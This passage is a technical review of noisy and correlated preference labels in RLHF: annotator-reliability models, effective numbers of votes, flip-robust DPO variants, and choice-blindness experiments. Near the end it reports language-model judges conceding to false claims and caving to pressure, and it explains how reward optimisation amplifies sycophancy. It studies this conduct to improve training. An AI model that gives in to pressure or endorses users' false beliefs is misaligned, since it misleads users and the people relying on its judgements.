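The amount of data matters too. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, writes that models such as Dawid-Skene need many labels per item to estimate reliability stably, citing a 2017 study of crowdsourcing methods by Zheng and colleagues. Ahn's own experiments suggest that they also need many items. Five language models rated texts, and Ahn measured how closely the combined ratings matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On all 1,600 news summaries in one dataset, Dawid-Skene scored 0.555 and a plain average scored 0.521. On random samples of 50 summaries, the scores were 0.529 and 0.526. When Ahn repeated the 50-item test with 30 random panels of five models, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than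 the plain average on all three datasets.

A confusion matrix for a five-point scale has 25 cells, and 50 ratings leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn's alternative describes each judge with five numbers, one for how closely the judge's ratings follow quality and four for how the judge uses the scale. It scored 0.556 on all the summaries and 0.550 on 50, keeping most of its advantage. The one-coin model is a similar compromise for preference labels.

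Some researchers avoid the problem by using the majority label. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the labels of eleven language models by majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

### Checks from outside the labels

The easiest check is to show people the same pair twice. If an annotator gives the same answer both times on 82% of pairs, we can treat the two answers as coming from two equally accurate annotators, and the agreement formula gives an accuracy of 90%. But this assumes that the annotator is equally likely to err on every pair. Someone who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent but may be wrong half the time. Repeated pairs can therefore only put an upper limit on accuracy, which in this example is 90%.

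Questions with known answers, often called gold questions, measure accuracy directly. They also work well with Dawid-Skene, because EM can fix the label probabilities for those items at 0 or 1 and estimate the rest as usual. Their main drawback is that many are needed. An annotator who gets 16 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. Asking every HelpSteer3-Preference annotator 20 gold questions would take 128,000 extra labels, more than it takes to label every pair in the dataset three times.

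Gold questions can also overestimate competence, because the pairs with undisputed answers tend to be easy. In Whitehill and colleagues' simulation, everyone would have scored perfectly on a test of easy images, including the annotators who were close to guessing on hard ones. Easy questions are more useful for detecting inattentive annotators than for identifying those with good judgement.

If the developer writes answers for closer pairs, the test measures agreement with the developer. That is appropriate when annotators are supposed to predict the developer's judgement. If the aim is to learn what the public prefers, it would remove annotators for holding the views the developer wanted to discover.

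An audit is a second check of existing labels, usually with more time or expertise. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It first compared the dataset's labels with the scores of eight highly rated reward models. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%.

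The reward models also learned from preference data, so they can't serve as an answer key. Yeh and colleagues therefore asked three people to relabel 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. Unlike the original annotators, these auditors could also rate both responses as good or both as bad.

Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. When a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the response labelled as preferred suggested asking the dog, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys. All eight reward models and most of the auditors disagreed with the original label on some pairs, and Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of these to simple mislabelling.

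They also examined pairs from groups where the auditors often disagreed with each other, and attributed only 2% of these cases to mislabelling. In 28%, the question was a matter of taste, such as where to travel. In another 29%, the auditors used different criteria, and in 37% they set different thresholds for the same criterion. Adding more auditors would show how common each view is, but not which of the original annotators had been competent.

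## What happens when annotators make the same mistakes on the same items?

Dawid-Skene and the agreement formula both assume that annotators err independently given the true label. But annotators on the same project share instructions, training and an interface, and any of these can lead them to the same wrong answer. If the guidelines emphasize thoroughness, many annotators will rate padded answers higher. If several annotators check a medical claim with the same AI assistant, they may all copy its mistake.

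Annotators who share none of these things still make correlated errors, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose everyone is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the pairs and 55% of the time on the hard half. If one person errs, the pair is probably hard, so the next person is more likely to err too. The correlation between two people's errors is then 0.21, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both people err on exactly the same pairs.

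### The effective number of votes

Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a single score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If the errors of every two annotators have correlation c, the average has the larger variance v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The effective number of votes is how many independent votes would give the same variance:

Effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

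Five votes with c = 0.4 are therefore equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent votes. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where neighbours often give similar answers.

| Votes | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The usual argument for collecting more votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with five voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

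Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote, no matter how many annotators are added. Suppose that on 40% of pairs, all the annotators repeat one person's opinion, and on the rest they vote independently. Then c is 0.4, and the majority of five is right 78% of the time instead of 84%. Even with unlimited annotators, the majority would be right only 88% of the time, because on the copied pairs it is no more accurate than one person.

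However, the effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate the majority vote is. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the majority vote of a very large group of annotators would be right on every pair, because annotators beat chance even on the hard ones. If they were right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 45% on hard ones, c would be almost the same (0.23), but the group's majority vote would be wrong on every hard pair. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, likewise warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

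### When a shortcut looks like the truth

Shared errors can also distort Dawid-Skene's estimates of annotators' competence. Suppose three annotators always prefer the longer response, which is better in 60% of pairs. Two experts judge the content and are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other and of length. The longer response appears first in half of the pairs.

The three length-followers always agree, so they win every majority vote. If EM starts from the majority labels, it estimates the followers' accuracy at 100%. It estimates the experts' accuracy at 58%, which is how often an expert chooses the longer response. An expert does so when the longer response is better and the expert is right, or when it is worse and the expert is wrong (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). In the next round, the followers' votes have infinite weight, so the estimates stay the same.

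Starting EM from a different point doesn't help. The table shows the results when it starts from the true accuracies, using the one-coin model and unlimited data.

| | Start | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each length-follower | 60% | 67% | 72% | 77% | 91% | 99.8% |
| Each expert | 90% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 67% | 58% |

EM moves away from the truth because the wrong accuracies fit the votes better. If the followers were right 60% of the time and erred independently, any two of them would agree on only 52% of items. They actually agree on every item, which fits an accuracy of 100% perfectly. The wrong accuracies fit the experts' votes poorly, because two independent annotators who were right 58% of the time would agree on 51% of items, whereas the experts agree on 82%. But the experts are only one pair of annotators, and the true accuracies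 fit all three pairs of followers poorly. On average, the wrong accuracies make the votes on each item about three times as probable as the true ones do, which multiplies to a factor of more than 10⁴⁸ over 100 items.

The resulting labels are right 60% of the time, even though either expert alone would have been right 90% of the time. Removing two of the followers would fix this. The agreement formula applied to the remaining follower and the two experts gives accuracies of 60%, 90% and 90%, and weighting their votes accordingly gives labels that are right 92% of the time. The two extra followers add no information, but their votes are enough to make the model discard the experts' votes.

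### Errors that more annotators do not remove

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three annotators in which assuming that annotators err independently reverses the answer. Annotators 1 and 3 have similar training and tend to agree, while annotator 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, annotator 1 votes for B and the other two vote for A. A method that uses each annotator's exact error rates but assumes independence gives A a 96.8% chance of being the true label, when the real chance is 3.8%. This combination of votes is rare whichever label is true, because it breaks the usual pattern of agreement, but it is 25 times as likely when B is true.

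The example is extreme. Annotators 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight combinations, assuming independence raises the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

Their theorems are more worrying, because they describe errors that adding judges doesn't remove. In the first theorem, every judge votes for A half the time whichever label is true, so a single vote gives no information about the label. But the judges mostly vote together when A is true, and their votes are scattered when B is true. As judges are added, a rule based on how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect, while a rule that assumes independence never does better than guessing the more common label.

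The second theorem shows that this can happen even when each judge is better than chance. For example, suppose that when B is better, 80% of judges vote for B. When A is better, 98% vote for A on four-fifths of pairs, but on the rest something misleads the judges and 98% vote for B. Each judge is right about 79% of the time when A is better and 80% when B is better. If A and B are equally likely to be better, a method that assumes independence is wrong on 10% of pairs however many judges vote, because under that assumption a 98% vote for B is overwhelming evidence for B. The best rule would choose A, because with many judges a vote that lopsided for B occurs only when A is better.

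A third theorem covers judges who all respond to the same hidden property of an item, such as its difficulty or a misleading style. Here too, a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep making avoidable errors even with unlimited judges.

All three theorems compare a rule based on the independence assumption with one that is given the true dependence between judges. In practice, that dependence must be estimated from the votes.

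### How correlated are model judges?

Kohli measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models labeling MNLI, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Majority voting scored 72.0% on their labels and Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

All nine models chose the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between 94% and 72%. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number of votes, to 1.94.

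The result also holds for preference comparisons. On RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge (95.5%).

Hossain and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the errors of smaller models. They made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two prompts each, and across three preference datasets the ten were equivalent to between 2.9 and 3.5 independent votes. Three more capable judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached 98%.

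Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three language tasks as Kohli and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also point out that the number depends on what the votes are used for. When used to estimate how a large group of people would split on an item, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels.

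### How correlated are human annotators?

Applying these figures to people would be a mistake. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. But the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the 100 that people had given it, without following individual annotators across items, so it can't capture errors shared by a particular team, for example because of its training. The correct answer was also defined as the majority of the same 100 labels, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct.

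*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) also compared people with language models, using ratings from 36 people. As a group of people grew, its average rating came much closer to everyone else's average, but averaging several language models helped only a little. The paper suggests that language models may be less independent than people. Accuracy was again measured against other people's ratings, so the comparison could not detect an error that everyone shared.

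Neither comparison used the people who label preference data, but the agreement rates from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work allow a rough estimate of c for such annotators. The most common of three labels matched the researchers 77% of the time, about four points less often than independent errors would predict. If the researchers were always right and occasional copying caused the whole shortfall, c would be about 0.44 and the three labels would be worth 1.6 votes. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, each would be right about 84% of the time, the expected match rate would be 78%, and c would be about 0.2. Small changes in these percentages would change the estimate considerably, so it is weak evidence for any particular value of c.

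Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, confirm that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. They propose that it could be high because annotators often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, and prolonged strain might shift their judgements in the same direction. For example, strained annotators might prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation over responses that move on to practical advice.

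In a hypothetical example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 each give one label. If the correlation within each group were 0.1, the 1,000 labels would provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. An estimate of how many people prefer a response would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. If a fifth of the labels also came from annotators under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response, that kind's overall share of votes would rise by 3 points. Correlation makes this shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

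This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Developers could test the hypothesis using annotator identities and timestamps. If it is true, choices should drift during long sessions, colleagues' choices should shift at the same time, and both effects should be strongest on distressing prompts. If the drift disappears after accounting for changes in prompts, models and instructions, that would be strong evidence against it.

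### Modelling the dependence

One remedy is to include the dependence in the statistical model. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let vⱼ be 1 if annotator j votes for A and 0 otherwise. For each possible true label,

log P(votes) = constant + Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ

Here hⱼ depends on the true label and sets how readily annotator j votes for A. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if annotators j and k tend to vote for A together. If all couplings are zero, the model is Dawid-Skene for two labels. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for redundant votes. If the couplings differ between the true labels, whether two annotators agree is also evidence about the true label.

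With six language models as judges, the version with different couplings was right more often than weighted voting on three tasks: 90% against 82% for whether a passage answers a question, 79% against 72% for toxicity, and 68% against 61% for whether a summary is accurate. The methods' settings were tuned by hand for best performance, and none of the tasks involved comparing two responses.

The number of couplings is the main obstacle to using this with people. Six judges have 15 couplings for each true label, but MultiPref's annotators would have more than 25,000, and two annotators typically share too few comparisons to estimate the coupling between them. A developer would have to estimate couplings for whole groups of annotators, such as teams or shifts.

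Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model shared causes more directly. They assume that each judge's score depends on the response's true quality and on a few hidden confounders, such as response length. Their method first separates direct links between particular judges' scores from the broad patterns that a hidden factor would cause across many judges. It then identifies which hidden factor is quality and uses that factor to score each response.

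They tested two versions with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. The table shows the share of items each method labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
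| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting and Dawid-Skene on every dataset, outscoring Dawid-Skene by more than 18 points on the two PKU datasets. CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three datasets.

The hard part is deciding which factor represents quality. By default, CARE-SVD chooses the factor that explains the most shared variation across judges. In the shortcut example, that factor would be length, because three of the five annotators judge by length alone. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the default can fail and suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to choose the factor instead.

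### Different explanations can fit the same votes

Medical statisticians met this problem earlier, when they used several imperfect tests to estimate how many patients had a disease. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence between tests biases the estimates of their accuracy. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not show which model is wrong. *Latent Class Analysis*, a work on diagnosing schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, describes the same difficulty with as many as ten tests, even though the competing models gave substantially different accuracy estimates.

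The shortcut example shows that a model can fit the votes perfectly and still be wrong. In one explanation of the votes, three annotators always choose the longer response, and two experts, whose errors are independent, are right 90% of the time. In another, the longer response is always better, so the same three annotators are always right, while the experts are right 58% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.63. Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of votes, so if a model is flexible enough to include both, even unlimited votes cannot determine which is correct.

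A few trusted answers can distinguish between the two explanations. A single pair in which the shorter response is better would rule out the second, and a random sample of ten pairs would include at least one 99% of the time. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, later work by Albert and Dodd similarly found that knowing the true status of even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. The trusted answers have to come from someone who doesn't share the annotators' mistake, so asking more people trained on the same guidelines would not be enough.

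Knowing how the annotators work also helps. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones are dependent, ideally before fitting the model. For preference data, this would mean recording which annotators had the same trainer, worked the same shift or used the same AI assistant.

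### Choosing more varied annotators

More varied annotators would reduce the correlation, but it is not obvious which differences matter. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues report stronger average coupling within model families than between them on two of their three tasks.

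Mixing strong and weak models worked better for Hossain and colleagues. Six strong judges were worth 1.9 independent votes on RewardBench, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. The weaker judges made different mistakes, but they also made more of them, and the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%.

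Li and colleagues looked for changes to panels of five or seven models that would make the panels more accurate and their errors more varied. They replaced at most two of the most accurate members with models that ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of error variety rose by 25% to 56%. The replacements helped because some of the best models were redundant, but choosing the replacements required the correct answers.

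If a third expert replaces one of the length-followers, fitting Dawid-Skene with EM from the majority vote gives almost correct accuracies of 61% for the followers and 90% for the experts. But the solution in which length determines the true label still has a higher likelihood. A developer who runs EM from many starting points and keeps the best fit, as people often do, could therefore choose that wrong solution.

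### What duplicated votes do to a reward model's confidence

Suppose five annotators who are each right 75% of the time all choose A. If they err independently, the odds that A is better are 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all five repeat one person's opinion, the probability is 75%. A reward model would learn a score gap of 5.5 from the first probability and 1.1 from the second.

If a reward model instead trains directly on the individual votes, copying every vote on a pair ten times leaves the best-fitting gap unchanged, because a 30–20 vote has the same gap as a 3–2 vote. But the copying makes the estimate look much more precise, with a standard error of 0.29 instead of 0.91. It also gives the pair ten times the weight in the training loss, so the model will fit that pair more closely at the expense of others.

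Counting votes as independent can also lead a developer to think one system is better than another when the evidence is weak. Hossain and colleagues compared two statistical tests on samples of 100 preference pairs, with each pair judged by ten models. One test treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, and the other treated each pair as one observation. On one category of prompts, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not in 28% of samples. On mathematics prompts, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

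In the shortcut example, the raw votes are a better training signal than Dawid-Skene's labels. The longer response gets, on average, 96% of the five annotators' votes when it is better and 64% when it is worse. A reward model that learned these shares would favour the longer response both times, but the reward gap would be 3.2 when it is better and only 0.6 when it is worse. Dawid-Skene labels the longer response as the winner with near certainty in both cases, which removes the information the experts' votes provided.

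All five annotators agree on 49% of the pairs, and the labels on these pairs are right 99% of the time. But the followers always choose the longer response, so the longer response wins every one of these pairs. A reward model trained only on these pairs could predict all the labels from length alone.

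## Which labelling errors wash out, and which does a reward model learn?

When labelling errors consistently favour longer answers, a reward model can learn that longer answers are better. Errors that don't consistently favour one kind of answer do less damage, but they still change what the model learns.

### Random flips

Suppose an annotator would choose response A over B with probability p, but a fraction e of all labels end up reversed, whatever the pair. A is then the recorded winner if the annotator chose A and the label is intact, or if they chose B and the label is reversed:

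P(A is the recorded winner) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

This is the Crowd-BT formula with the same reliability, 1 − e, for everyone. If e is below 0.5, a response that people prefer still wins most of its recorded comparisons, so the order of the responses stays the same, but the size of the gap between them changes. The table shows what Bradley-Terry learns from unlimited labels when e is 0.2.

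| True score gap | True chance that A wins | Recorded chance | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

Large gaps in reward shrink the most. A serious flaw that should lower the reward three times as much as a minor one lowers it only about twice as much. This matters in the final training step, where the reward is traded off against a penalty for drifting from the original model.

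The learned gaps also no longer add up. If A's true score is 1 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, the first two rows imply a learned gap of 1.56 between A and C, but comparing A with C directly gives 1.22. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all three comparisons produces a gap between these two values. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the ranking is still correct, because flips change every response's win rate by the same formula.

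Flips also make each label less informative. With 40% of labels reversed, a 60–40 preference looks like 52–48, which takes far more labels to distinguish from a tie. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. Compared with no flips, that is 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

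More labels cannot restore the true gaps, but a different training loss can, if the developer knows e. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose one called robust DPO, or rDPO. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that says A won, and L(B) the loss for the opposite label. When the recorded winner is A, rDPO uses

Loss = [(1 − e)L(A) − eL(B)]/(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, this is 1.33 L(A) − 0.33 L(B). If the annotator chose A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time, which gives that loss, and B 20% of the time, which gives 1.33 L(B) − 0.33 L(A). The L(B) terms cancel in the average, which leaves L(A), the loss without any flips.

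An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds eL(B) where rDPO subtracts it, which is a form of label smoothing. The flips have already made the labels look less certain, so with plentiful data cDPO shrinks the gaps a second time. The flips reduce a true gap of 3 to 1.22, and cDPO reduces it further to 0.68. The method can still help when a model would otherwise memorise individual wrong labels.

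Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. They scored the results with the sentiment classifier that defined the true preferences. DPO scored 0.88, cDPO scored 0.83, and rDPO scored 0.99, matching DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

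A more recent test found a smaller benefit. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on flipped labels with a DPO model trained on clean ones, so a method that fully undid the damage would win about half the time. Plain DPO won 40.7% on average. The two corrections, rDPO and cDPO, won 45.3% and 36.8%, even though both used the true flip rate. The paper's method, which gives less weight to labels that look wrong, won more than 53% at every flip rate. Some of its advantage must come from something other than finding flips, because it beat a model trained on clean labels and at most half of the labels it flagged were really flipped.

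One weakness of rDPO is that a label keeps pulling two scores apart even after the model is confident in the recorded winner. In DPO this pull stops, but rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to the pull of every label, which is 0.33 when e is 0.2. Over many labels, the extra pulls from right and wrong labels offset each other. If a pair has only one label, nothing offsets the extra pull unless the network learns from similar pairs.

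Developers also rarely know e. A response that wins 64% of its comparisons could have a lead of 1 with 20% of labels flipped, or a lead of 0.57 with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of e and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Assuming a single flip rate ignores differences in difficulty, which GLAD accounts for, and this can distort comparisons between pairs. If annotators reverse 40% of labels on long technical answers, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 0.37. If they reverse only 5% on short answers, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.89. The gap that is actually smaller then appears more than twice as large as the other.

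*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair of responses. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts the rate from the length of each response, the probability the language model assigns to each, and the model's implied reward for each. It puts the predicted rate into the flip formula and alternates between training the language model and the flip predictor.

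FA-DPO was tested by reversing the labels on pairs picked by a randomly generated rule based on the same kinds of features. With 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 65% of clean test pairs correctly after DPO, 64% after rDPO and 79% after FA-DPO. The rule reversed every label on the pairs it picked, so a method that learned the rule could correct those labels. Real annotators are unlikely to be so consistent. Like the proof for RE-PO, the convergence proof for FA-DPO also assumes that the language model already has the right preference probabilities.

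A more basic limitation is that the method's features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. For example, it uses the size of the difference in length but not which response is longer. It can therefore learn that people make more mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but not that those mistakes favour the longer response, which is the kind of error a reward model learns.

### Do people notice a wrong label?

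*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if a label no longer matched their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. But on four of the 20, the page showed the response they had rejected and said they had chosen it.

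The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 workers, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

The written explanations were more mixed. In 42 cases, people gave reasons that fitted the swapped response. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In 69 cases, the reasons fitted the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered what they liked and did not notice that the text had changed. The remaining 71 explanations were too vague to classify.

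The workers made each choice before the swap, and an ordinary labelling project would have recorded that choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. The page also hid the other response, which made the swap harder to spot, and Wu notes that professional tools often keep both in view. Still, the result suggests that asking annotators to justify their labels would catch few recording errors. Wu also argues that people partly construct their preferences as they answer, which is a separate problem from flipped labels.

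Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

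The models could do this well because their earlier explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu had them answer with only a letter at first, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false claims.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told each model which response it had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A prompt that hints at the preferred answer could therefore push a whole panel of model judges towards it.

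### What accuracy misses

Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic-HH, reversing a growing share of the labels at random, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table gives the results for DeBERTa, the smaller of two networks, with 86 million parameters.

| Training labels reversed | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs on which the higher-scoring response changed |
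|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

A reward model trained with 10% of labels reversed ranked one test pair in nine differently from a model trained on clean labels, but it was almost as accurate. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels with a different random seed would presumably change some of these rankings too.

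The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses was far more sensitive. It halved when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, a larger network. The flip formula predicts that small gaps should halve at 25%, so much of this is the expected change of scale. Accuracy doesn't reflect that change because it counts only which response scores higher. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong before any were reversed. If 12.5% are already wrong at random, reversing another 10% raises the total to 20%.

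Wu also tested whether the damage to the reward models affected the answers people would get. The test used best-of-N, in which a reward model picks the best of N answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the reward models choose among them, and scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. As the share of reversed labels grew, the benefit of choosing from more answers shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. Every damaged reward model still gave its chosen answers higher scores as N grew, which Wu describes as an illusion of progress. That would happen with any reward model, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. Since the judge was also a reward model, the test measures how far the damaged models departed from the clean one and doesn't directly measure quality.

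Older work suggested much greater sensitivity to flipped labels. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which flipping 10 percentage points more of the labels could lower a trained model's win rate by 30 points. That figure shows how large the effect can get in models that are now old. It also measures the quality of the language model's answers, which can get worse while the reward model's accuracy barely changes. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against a version trained on clean labels to 45.9%, about four points below the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

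Two of Wu's results show the limits of using random flips to predict the effects of labelling errors. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the average gap almost vanished, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The scores also depended more on response length as Wu flipped more labels at random. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information, yet longer responses still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That tendency must have come from the network or its earlier training.

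Large errors can go unnoticed in real datasets too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### A bias that every annotator shares

Now suppose that nobody clicks the wrong button, but every annotator slightly overrates answers that agree with the user. A user states a false belief, and one answer corrects it while the other agrees. The correct answer should score 0.5 higher, but annotators add 0.8 to the agreeing answer's score. The agreeing answer therefore leads by 0.3 in the labels and wins 57% of comparisons.

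As in the example of annotators under strain, more labels would not remove the bias, and would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Adding random flips doesn't help either, because a 20% flip rate only shrinks the agreeing answer's lead from 0.3 to 0.18.

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, is the best-studied example. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias like this passes from the labels to the reward model. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response matter, because comparing two agreeing responses reveals nothing about whether annotators like agreement.

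Whether the reward model favours agreeing responses depends on the log-odds that the agreeing response wins a mixed pair, averaged over all the mixed pairs that the original language model might produce. If Bradley-Terry can represent the preferences exactly, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score precisely when this average is positive. If Bradley-Terry can represent the preferences only approximately, the average must be large enough to outweigh the error.

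Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than correcting responses. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing response says something outrageous. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so correcting responses get the higher average score.

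The bias also has no political direction, because an annotator who rewards agreement favours whichever side of an argument the user takes. Balancing a dataset between the two sides therefore does not remove the bias.

### How optimisation amplifies the bias

A lead of 0.3 is small, and a reward model with such a lead looks almost neutral. Training the language model on that reward can make the effect much larger. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift gives each response a new probability proportional to

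original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of optimisation, or how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief half the time. At β = 5, the odds of agreeing become e^(5 × 0.3), or about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Rate of agreement with biased labels | Rate with unbiased labels |
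|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 38% |
| 5 | 82% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% |

The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 5% of the time, optimisation at β = 5 would raise the rate to 19%. If it never agreed, the rate would stay at zero.

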